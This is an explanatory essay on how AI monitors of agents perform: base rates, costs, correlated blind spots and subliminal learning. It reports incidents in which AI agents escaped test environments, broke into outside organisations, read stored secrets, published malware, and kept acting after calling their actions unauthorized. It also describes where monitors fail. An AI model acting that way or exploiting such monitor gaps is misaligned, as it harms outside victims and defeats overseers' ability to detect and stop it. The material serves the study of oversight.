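Suppose that in 40% of leaks the assistant states a blood group where the address should be, and that the other 60% look just like correct answers. Then TV is 0.4 and the limit is 70%. The best monitor flags every blood group, which catches 40% of leaks with no false alarms, and (40% + 100%)/2 is 70%. A more intelligent model can't do better, because it can't distinguish the other leaks from correct answers either.

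The inequality is old, but Xu built tests in which TV is known, to measure how far real monitors fall short of it. In the main test, the assistant stated one of four interchangeable values for a personal detail, and the customer's true value was chosen at random. TV was therefore 0 for a single record. Some monitors also received a second run of the same request, with a different customer's data in the system. If the answer changed between the runs, it had depended on somebody else's data. Other monitors received the customer's true value from storage. Xu tested each arrangement with and without a rule to compare the values and block the reply if they differed.

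| What the monitor received | Balanced accuracy without the rule | Balanced accuracy with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One record | 50.5% | 50.4% (it had to imagine the second run) |
| One record and an executed second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One record and the stored true value | 68.2% | 100% |

When the models imagined the second run, their value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four values, because they mostly repeated the value they had already seen. They could also answer that they were unable to verify the reply, which was correct for a single record, but they did so only 12.6% of the time.

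The stored value is the closest of these to a memory. With the true answer in the context window but no rule, the monitors averaged 68.2%, and one scored 49%. So even when software retrieves the right old record, the monitor also needs instructions on what to compare with what. It needs instructions even when a single record contains all the evidence. In a version where every leaked value was the wrong kind of thing for the request, nine models averaged 60.9%, while a 20-line program scored 100%. Adding one sentence that asked whether the value was the right kind raised the average of seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%.

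Someone also has to choose how much of each reply the monitor compares. When monitors compared only the detail the customer had asked for, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but 1.4% of leaks in passing remarks elsewhere in the reply. Comparing the whole reply caught 90.4% of the leaks in passing remarks but also flagged 75.7% of clean replies, because an assistant rarely words an answer the same way twice.

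These figures come from one author and mostly from synthetic conversations, although a test on a real fault in server software gave similar results. The most capable models Xu tested were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and current ones may need the rule less. The method also worked less evenly on sycophancy, which means agreeing with whatever opinion the user has expressed. With a second run and the rule, the average was 83.9%, but one model stayed at 50%. These caveats don't affect the 50% limit on a single record at a TV of 0, which follows from the records and applies to any model.

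To catch the customer list leaving in two steps, a monitor has to compare sessions. Xu cites an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026) in which an attack was spread over several changes to a shared codebase. Monitors that received more of the raw history remained easy to evade. A monitor that tracked suspicious links between the changes did much better, and in an ensemble it cut the share of gradual attacks that went undetected from 93% to 47%.

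### Re-reading old logs

People can also search a log later for things nobody thought to look for at the time. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days later Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own stored test runs for similar incidents, and within a day it found three in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

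The first search missed the fourth incident, which dated from January and came to light in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, that contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

Anthropic already had these transcripts and searched them because it had a new question. Using a better model can help too. A company can give this year's transcripts to next year's model, but it can't send a sharper guard back to watch last year's shift. If the same monitor rereads the same log with the same instructions, it will still have the same blind spots. A crude first filter adds more, since in this case a transcript with no recognisable sign of internet access would never have reached Claude.

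Searching on this scale is slow and expensive. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) notes that almost no other developer could have done it, and that Anthropic still didn't find a January incident until August. Late discovery doesn't undo the harm. In one of the incidents, malicious software that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems.

A company's own log may not be the only record, or the first to reveal a problem. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* reports that Transluce, a research lab, found traces of OpenAI's agents on the open web and told the company about them while OpenAI was doing its own review.

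All of this requires an intact log. An agent that can write to its own log can delete the evidence, so the log should be kept on a system the agent can't reach. Software can also add to each entry a short fingerprint computed from the previous entry, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain. Someone who recomputed every later fingerprint could hide the change, unless a copy of the latest fingerprint was kept elsewhere. The chain can reveal tampering, but it can't restore what was lost or show events that the software never recorded.

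Someone must also decide how long to keep the log. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after six months, it would have had no January transcripts to search in August. Six months is the minimum that the EU's AI Act sets for keeping the logs of high-risk AI systems. But old transcripts take up storage and may contain passwords and customer data that a thief could use, and keeping them for a long time has drawbacks for the people who appear in them. If a company deletes its transcripts after a year, no later monitor, however good, can look back further than that.

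## How much can an AI monitor watch, and who reads its alerts?

An AI monitor can read nearly everything that AI agents produce in a day, while people can read very little of it. But the monitor costs money to run, covers only the systems where a company has turned it on, and mostly relies on people to act on its alerts.

### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor is GPT-5.4 Thinking, and it reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. It receives the whole record, including the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning the agent writes out as it works), and assigns a category and a severity. People see only the sessions it flags. Less than 0.1% of the company's internal coding traffic went unmonitored,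 mainly in custom or local set-ups.

Over five months the monitor read tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of those came from staff who were deliberately testing the system. No real session reached the highest level, which is meant for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. In one case an agent got an "access denied" error and tried several ways around it before complying. OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made such cases less common but did not eliminate them.

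People could not have done this reading. If "tens of millions" means 20 million sessions and a person needs five minutes for each, reading them all would take about 1.7 million hours, or roughly 1,900 people working full time for the five months.

The number of alerts also puts a ceiling on the false-alarm rate. Even if all 1,000 moderate alerts were false, that would be one in 20,000 sessions, or 0.005%. It comes to about seven alerts a day, which a small team can read with care. (There may have been many more alerts of lower severity.)

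The number of alerts doesn't show what share of misbehaviour the monitor catches. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 alerts were about real misbehaviour. The monitor would have caught 83% of the sessions where agents misbehaved that badly if there were 600 of them, but only 5% if there were 10,000. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet measure with confidence how much its monitor misses in ordinary traffic. The monitor caught every attempt in a test where an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI says the test is easier in several respects than real work.

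The absence of top-level alerts has the same weakness. If something never happens in n independent tries, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n, which for 20 million sessions is one in 6.7 million. Here, that limit applies to the rate of alerts. If the monitor would catch half of all scheming sessions, the limit on the rate of scheming is twice as high. If skilful scheming is a blind spot, the absence of alerts puts no limit on how often it happens.

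### One bad session in 10,000

People can comfortably read seven alerts a day, but a monitor whose error rates look good can easily produce a thousand times more. Suppose agents run 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 100 are bad. A monitor with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 90 of the bad sessions and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. At five minutes per alert, reading them all takes about 840 hours a day. That requires 105 people on eight-hour shifts, each finding on average less than one real case per shift.

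The reason is easiest to see in odds:

true alerts : false alerts = (bad sessions : harmless sessions) × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is 90 times the false-alarm rate, so an alert multiplies the odds that a session is bad by 90. But those odds start at 1 to 9,999, so after an alert they are still about 1 to 111. For half of the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 while the hit rate stayed the same.

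A company can raise the threshold, or have a second monitor read whatever the first one flags. The table shows both options. The figures for stricter thresholds assume that scores follow the bell curves of signal detection theory, and the figures for the second stage assume a monitor with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Arrangement | Bad sessions caught | Bad sessions missed | False alerts a day | Hours of reading a day |
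|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, 1% false alarms | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 841 |
| Stricter threshold, 0.1% false alarms | 70 | 30 | 1,000 | 89 |
| Stricter threshold, 0.01% false alarms | 46 | 54 | 100 | 12 |
| Two stages with independent errors | 81 | 19 | 100 | 15 |
| Two stages, but the second repeats a fifth of the first one's false alarms | 81 | 19 | 2,000 | 173 |

The strict threshold and the second stage can each reduce the reading to what two people can manage. The strict threshold loses almost half of the hits, whereas the second stage loses 9 out of 90, but most of the second stage's advantage depends on assuming that the two monitors make independent errors. If whatever misled the first monitor also misleads the second in one out of five false alarms, the reading takes over eleven times as long.

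A second stage can't catch anything that the first one clears, because it never receives those sessions. OpenAI's newer system partly addresses this. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, its first stage uses detectors that need little compute to look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity, and the company also passes on a random 5% of what they clear.

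In the invented example, a 5% sample would send about 49,500 extra sessions a day to the second monitor, including on average one missed case every two days. The sample would catch very little, but it would give the company a rough estimate of how many cases it misses. Over 30 days it should contain about 15 of the 300 missed cases, so each case found represents 20. The estimate includes only the kinds of case that the second monitor can recognise. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the sample would also add about 500 false alerts a day, which would take 41 hours to read.

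### The price of reading everything

At published July 2026 prices, having a model grade one coding transcript cost between $0.04 and $0.89 in a comparison of models as monitors. At those rates, grading a million sessions a day would cost $40,000 to $890,000 a day, or about $15 million to $325 million a year. Longer transcripts cost more because providers charge by the token.

Human readers would cost much more. At an assumed $60 an hour, a five-minute reading costs $5, so reading every session would cost $5 million a day and require more than 10,000 people. Reading only the one-stage monitor's alerts would take 840 hours and cost about $50,000 a day, which is more than the cost of having the cheapest model read all million sessions. A developer may therefore save more by cutting false alarms than by finding a cheaper model.

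Stages also help with the price. If the cheapest model reads everything and the most expensive one reads only the 10,089 flagged sessions, the bill comes to about $49,000 a day. (This assumes that the cheap model has the error rates of the example, which someone would have to check.)

OpenAI's system uses the same idea with more stages. After the lightweight detectors, a language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If that model finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, a further stage compares the transcript with network logs and other records from outside the conversation. Frontier training runs and the company's internal coding traffic go directly to the language model's review.

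OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running models, as opposed to training them) being monitored, though the share varies a great deal between kinds of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not say how much of its total compute it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate the total overhead. Using this much compute gives a company an obvious reason not to monitor work that looks safe.

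### A test environment with no AI monitor

The 99.9% figure referred to internal coding, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards to see what they were capable of. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its chain-of-thought monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". It had concentrated them on coding agents and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work.

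A monitor would have had plenty to read. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Some wrote in their reasoning that they were going beyond their task. One called its actions "arguably unauthorized" and continued.

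The environment did have ordinary security tools that look at network traffic and account activity, and they raised alerts. OpenAI gives the sequence of events in its technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Staff noticed an agent exchanging messages on an improvised board, and agents using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know the significance of this |
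| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after a shared service had failed | Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the service, took it offline and repaired it; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
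| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the runs, and on 20 July connected them to Hugging Face |

The May warning came from people. The June alert was a hit in every sense used so far: the tool flagged bad behaviour, a person read the alert, and the responders identified the right test. The run continued anyway. One plausible reason is that scanning a network looks normal in a hacking test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others, and OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

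On 19 July the problem was the delay between the alert and the response. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the active runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained control of machines in OpenAI's research infrastructure. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alert.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that the company's monitoring was inadequate. That seems right, for two separate reasons. No AI monitor was reading the agents' transcripts, and the warnings that did arrive led to too little action. Wider coverage would fix the first problem but would not ensure that people act on warnings.

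### Would the current monitor have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. On 29 October, the company said it had replayed the recorded behaviour through its newer system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before the breach. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, notes that nobody has published an independent validation.

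The replay is limited evidence. During its investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitors better at recognising the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident. If the replay included those improvements, it tested the system on the same case used to improve it. Replaying one known incident also can't show how often the same settings would raise false alarms on a normal day.

The timing is also a little puzzling. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the outside internet on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers. An alert half an hour after they reached the internet would have come about three days before the extraction. The replay probably uses a later event as the start of the escape, which would mean that the system either missed the first contact with the internet or treated it as less serious than an escape.

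The biggest gap in the claim is that a page 30 hours ahead would have helped only if it had persuaded someone to stop the agents. Staff already had an alert two weeks before the breach, and they let the run continue. The page might well have persuaded them, since a report that agents have escaped and are looking for a way into other companies' systems is harder to explain away than a network scan. But a replay can't test how staff would have responded.

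Better evidence comes from September, when a model in a live training run found a way onto the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI says its monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company then paused its frontier reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened containment. But this is one success, reported by the company that runs the monitor, with no count of the cases the monitor missed.

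cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from a European policy think tank, is more pessimistic. It argues that a warning sign spread over millions of sessions "has no usable hit rate", and that this explains why OpenAI's first useful leads came from infrastructure data, not from the agents' reasoning. The first half of the argument is the problem of the 9,999 false alerts in other words. But the incident is weak evidence that reasoning traces have this problem, because no monitor was reading them at the time. The September case suggests that a monitor can pick out at least some escapes quickly.

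Coverage has grown a lot since July. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system now covers all internal traffic of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, as well as every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship. For somewhat weaker models, down to those just above GPT-5.5 Thinking, it covers most work, so another case like ExploitGym could still go unmonitored. An AI monitor may also miss actions in the work it covers. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that outside evaluators examined the system as it stood in July and found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from it.

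### Readers who stop reading, and readers who agree

About 99% of the one-stage monitor's alerts are false, so a person who dismissed them all unread would almost always be right. Doctors are in a similar position when prescribing software warns them about drug interactions and allergies. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a research review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such warnings. Many of the overrides were reasonable because the warnings didn't matter for the patient in question, but clinicians in the habit of dismissing warnings don't reliably notice the few that do matter.

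Even a conscientious reader may miss real cases, because they make up just under 1% of her alerts. That is close to the rarest condition in the baggage-search experiments, where people missed 30% of targets. If she did as badly with transcripts, she would miss 27 of the 90 real cases, and she and the monitor together would catch 63% of bad sessions instead of 90%. Her miss rate may be different for transcripts, and she may do better with more time. Still, she can't act on bad sessions that the monitor doesn't flag, so its hit rate is an upper limit on the share she can catch.

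Adding an AI investigator between the monitor and the reader raises the share of true alerts, which should help with both problems. But the reader then starts from a report that contains a verdict instead of from the transcript, and people tend to go along with verdicts. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists on mammograms shown with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set, the suggestion was wrong for 12 of 40 cases. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated about 82% and 45% correctly.

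So experience protected the radiologists somewhat, but even the experts did far worse when shown a wrong suggestion. Someone reviewing an investigator's report is in a similar position but has less practice, since few people have spent years reading agent transcripts. She also sees only what the investigator passes on, so if it wrongly dismisses a case as harmless, she may never see a report on it. A company could send reviewers some of the dismissed cases, and hide the investigator's verdict until they have formed their own view. Both measures would add to the reading that the investigator was supposed to reduce.

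There may be no real alternative to AI readers for very large cases. Wijk and colleagues, three researchers from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of the Hugging Face attack and spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They write that they had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". Their software distinguished two kinds of tampering so poorly that they merged the categories. The work used about $400,000 in API credits (paid access to the models), or roughly $300 per transcript, though this also covered their experiments and the analysis of the messages. Finding out what happened in a transcript is a very different task from grading it, which can cost less than a dollar.

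OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a highest-priority alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, whereas the new rule makes pausing the default. If the rule had been in force on 19 July, it would have called for a pause at about 12:33, some two hours before the agents took the secrets.

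When OpenAI's system monitors customers' agents and can step in automatically, it pauses the conversation and shows the user what it found. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their security teams. The system does not routinely pass flagged cases to OpenAI's reviewers. A user who wants the task finished may be too willing to let the agent continue.

The other option is to act before anyone has read the alert. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a central switch called Control Room. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the monitor that watches a frontier training run can trigger a shutdown of the run, and the model stops generating text within 35 seconds of the decision. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests to the models it covers until it works again.

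Letting the monitor stop what it flags removes the delay of 19 July and the hesitation of 27 June, but a false alarm then interrupts real work instead of wasting five minutes of a reader's time. In the invented example, such a monitor would halt 9,999 harmless sessions a day. At the strictest threshold in the table, it would halt only 100 harmless sessions but let 54 of the 100 bad ones run.

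## Why do copies of one model miss the same things?

A second monitor can greatly reduce how much people have to read, as long as it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Another copy of the same model will repeat most of them, because the same weights produce nearly the same verdict on the same text.

### Same weights, same text

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and software picks one. The weights and the text so far determine these probabilities. If one copy has a 95% chance of scoring a transcript 2 out of 10, so does every other copy that receives the same transcript and instructions.

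Copies of one model give different verdicts mainly because the software picks tokens partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the picks are, and at zero the software always takes the most likely token. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reviews measurements of AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. At temperature zero, open models on researchers' own machines gave the same verdict every time, while GPT-4o's verdicts still varied somewhat. At higher temperatures, the open models' verdicts varied substantially.

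Even so, running the same model again usually changes the scores less than switching to a different model does. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, one judge model's scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.05 over ten runs. The scores of three different judge models had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.22.

Averaging, as Apollo Research's repeated scoring showed, reduces only the random part of an error. If a model misjudges a transcript by b points on average, and its scores vary around that average with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of the mean of m runs is

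b² + σ²/m.

Suppose a transcript deserves an 8 and the threshold is 7, but the model underrates this kind of behaviour by 2 points, so its scores centre on 6. If the standard deviation between runs is 1 point, a single run reaches the threshold about 16% of the time. The average of twenty runs stays very close to 6 and almost never reaches the threshold, so averaging makes a miss more likely in this case.

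Raising an alert when any of the twenty runs reaches 7 would catch this transcript about 97% of the time, but it would also cause more false alarms. It works only because the scores vary enough for some runs to reach 7. If the model's scores centred on 2, twenty runs would be no better than one. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a wrong answer a self-consistent error if fifteen further random samples all repeat it. Someone who sees the same answer sixteen times may take the repetition as confirmation.

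Companies mostly use copies to divide the work, so each transcript is read only once. Suppose an agent uses the same trick in 50 sessions. If each reading has an independent 90% chance of missing the trick, the probability that at least one reading catches it is still 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. But if the copies share a blind spot for the trick, they all miss it and all 50 sessions pass.

### How a blind spot can spread to other models

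Monitors built from the same base model can share a blind spot even if they aren't exact copies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two Llama models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time, against the 33% expected from random wrong answers. One of the two also reads images, and its developer built it on a text-only model related to the other.

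A buyer can't always tell which models are related. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

A model can also pick up another model's errors by training on its outputs, most obviously when those outputs are used as labels. The monitor described earlier gave a score of 0 to an agent that had replaced the computer's clock. If a developer trains a new monitor on verdicts like that one, the new monitor learns that tampering with clocks is harmless. A person who checks the labels could find this mistake.

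One model can also pass traits to another through training data in a way that checking the data would not reveal. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a number and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Another student, trained on numbers from a teacher that tended to give harmful answers, gave such answers about 10% of the time. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning.

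They found the effect only when teacher and student had the same base model or closely matched ones, and their mathematical result helps to explain why. Training the teacher moves its weights in some direction from their starting point. If a student with the same starting weights takes a small step towards imitating the teacher, on any text, its weights can't move against that direction, so it tends to pick up whatever the teacher had learned. The result doesn't apply to a student with different starting weights. A model that had the same numbers in its context window, but was not trained on them, did not acquire the preference.

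Later work has loosened the condition. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models whose whole training history is public, and varied what the teacher and student had in common. They counted a run as a transfer if the student preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did.

| What teacher and student shared | Runs with transfer | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
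|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

So transfer can happen without a shared base model, but it is much weaker. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same contrast for a skill. A student with the same base model as its teacher learned to count letters better from the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, but a student with a different base model did not improve.

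How often this happens in ordinary training is less clear. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats. A student with the smallest add-on then named the cat 87% of the time, while a student whose weights were all trained did so only 3% of the time. Students with large add-ons barely acquired the preference at first, but they did acquire it when Feng and colleagues penalised big changes to the weights or supplied more data. So the effect seems to come from any restriction that keeps a student close to its starting point, and developers use such restrictions routinely.

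None of these experiments tested whether a monitor's blind spot passes from teacher to student. It seems plausible, since preferences, harmful tendencies and skills all pass this way, but it is too early to quantify.

Shared training data can have an effect even when models start from different weights. In a second set of models, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 48% of runs when teacher and student shared only the training text, and in 37% when they shared only the starting weights. Human labels are another kind of shared data. If several developers buy labels from people who overlook the same behaviour, their monitors may all learn to overlook it.

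Finally, monitors from different companies can share instructions, including any gap in how those instructions define bad behaviour. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that, on one dataset, judges with the same style of prompt shared no more errors than judges with different styles. But the styles differed only in whether a judge compared two answers directly or rated each one first, so the result is weak evidence about instructions that leave out a whole category of harm.

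### The chance that two monitors both miss

Suppose two monitors each miss a share q of bad cases, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, which runs from 0 (only chance overlap) to 1 (exactly the same misses). The probability that both miss a bad case is

P(both miss) = q² + ρq(1 − q).

The term q² is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and ρq(1 − q) is the extra overlap from shared errors. Dividing by q gives the probability that one monitor misses a case that the other has already missed, q + ρ(1 − q). With q at 10%:

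| Error correlation ρ | Both miss | Chance that the second misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

If an alert from either monitor counts, adding the second raises the hit rate from 90% to 99% when the correlation between their misses is 0, and to 94.5% when it is 0.5. At a correlation of 1, the hit rate stays at 90%.

The same formula works for false alarms, with the false-alarm rate in place of q, and even a low correlation can greatly increase them. In the earlier example of a million sessions a day, a correlation of only 0.19 multiplied the two-stage system's false alerts by twenty. When errors are rare, they seldom overlap by chance, so nearly all of the overlap comes from the correlation.

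### What a large ensemble is worth

A company may instead average the scores of n monitors. If their errors are equally large and every pair has correlation ρ, the average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent monitors. This is the effective number of monitors. At a correlation of 0.5, two monitors are worth 1.33, ten are worth 1.82 and a hundred are worth 1.98. However many the company adds, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies the formula to a panel of AI judges, with the result that the title gives.

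The correlation between two copies' errors depends on how much of the error is noise. If a model's systematic error varies from transcript to transcript with a standard deviation of 2 points, and random sampling of the model's output adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation is 2²/(2² + 1²), or 0.8. Any number of these copies is then worth at most 1.25 independent monitors.

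The formula for the effective number uses the correlation between errors in the monitors' scores, while the two-monitor formula uses the correlation between their misses, which also depends on the threshold. If the scores for bad cases follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, and each monitor misses 10% of them, the correlation between misses is only about 0.25. The two monitors then miss the same 3.2% of bad cases. Putting 0.5 into the two-monitor formula would give 5.5% instead.

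Correlating the raw scores over a mixture of bad and harmless transcripts would be a worse mistake, because two perfect monitors would agree completely even though neither misses anything.

An average correlation can also hide errors concentrated in a subgroup of judges. Hossain and colleagues show that in this case the measured correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable. They also warn that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Good judges who share many errors may still do better as a panel than poor judges who share few.

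### Why separate development is not enough

Monitors with nothing in common can also miss the same cases, because some cases are harder than others. Two NASA researchers, Eckhardt and Lee, worked this out for software in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). Engineers hoped to make critical programs safer by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote on the results, much as an aircraft carries spare hardware. Eckhardt and Lee examined what happens if the chance of failure depends on the input.

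Two coins illustrate the idea. They don't influence each other, but they are always tossed under the same condition. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half of the time. Two unrelated coins would both land tails 25% of the time, but these do so 26% of the time, because ½ × 0.4² + ½ × 0.6² = 0.26.

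For monitors, let θ be the probability that a separately built monitor misses a particular bad case. Then

P(both miss) = average of θ² = q² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if every bad case is equally hard, so in practice separately built monitors will fail together more often than independence predicts. Suppose monitors miss 90% of bad cases with probability 0.02 and the other 10% with probability 0.82. Each monitor misses 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 10% of bad cases. Two monitors both miss

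0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 6.8%

instead of 1%, which corresponds to a correlation between misses of 0.64.

In the extreme case, the model has no randomness, so its copies either all miss a given transcript or all catch it. θ is then always 0 or 1, and the correlation is 1.

The rule for combining verdicts matters a lot in hard cases. The table shows the share of bad cases that the whole ensemble misses.

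| Monitors | Any alert counts, independent misses | Any alert counts, some hard cases | Majority vote, independent misses | Majority vote, some hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 9.3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 9.6% |

If one alert is enough to flag a case, each extra monitor adds some chance of catching a hard case, but also adds false alarms. Under a majority vote, five monitors do worse than three, because most monitors miss a hard case and a larger vote makes the wrong result more likely. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in one of their examples, where seven programs failed less often than any smaller or larger number. In another, it took seventeen programs to be as safe as five would be if they failed independently.

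### An experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The 27 programs that passed an acceptance test then ran on a million random inputs.

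Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If they had failed independently, more than one would have failed on about 126 of the million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. In one shared fault, programmers forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the point chosen as the corner can be either in the middle or at an end. Students at both universities made the shared mistakes, so common teaching can't be the whole explanation. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others. They also suggest that testing removes unusual mistakes more easily, so the ones left are the common ones. That could happen with monitors too, if developers all test them on the same obvious examples.

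Programs with the same fault did not always fail on the same inputs. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases. This mistake made each program fail between 71 and 206 times, but it caused two or more to fail on the same input only eight times. Two monitors with a similar weakness may likewise miss different transcripts, so the correlation has to be measured from their actual misses rather than inferred from a description of how they work.

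The experiment used student programmers and one small problem, and Knight and Leveson say the result may not generalize. They conclude only that a voting system may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that separate versions are useless.

### Consistency and common repair

Copying also has advantages. Identical copies apply the same standard, apart from random variation, so the verdict on a transcript doesn't depend on which copy reads it. A hit rate measured on one copy also holds for the others if they have the same settings and read similar transcripts, whereas a security firm would have to test each guard.

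Copying helps most with fixing blind spots. When a developer finds one, a single change to the instructions or weights can remove it from every copy at once, whereas a thousand human guards would all need retraining, and some would forget the training. In the tests described earlier, one added sentence made monitors much better at spotting leaked customer data.

But copies of a model are poor at finding their shared blind spots, because no copy raises an alert that would show what the others missed. A person, a different model or a victim of an attack usually has to find them first.

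Correcting different monitors in the same way can also make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this problem in separately written programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the diversity between them. A company with three different monitors might correct all of them using one list of known misses. Each monitor would improve, but their remaining misses would probably overlap more.

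A bad fix reaches every copy as quickly as a good one. A sentence added to the monitor's instructions to stop false alarms about backup scripts could also make every copy pass a theft labelled "backup". A developer can limit this risk by running the old and new versions on the same transcripts for a while and having a person read the transcripts that only the old version flags.

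## Do different models, or people, catch what one model misses?

Copies of a model share blind spots, so adding a model from another developer, or a person, can help. But either usually helps much less than a truly independent monitor would, because models from different developers make many of the same mistakes, and people share blind spots too.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

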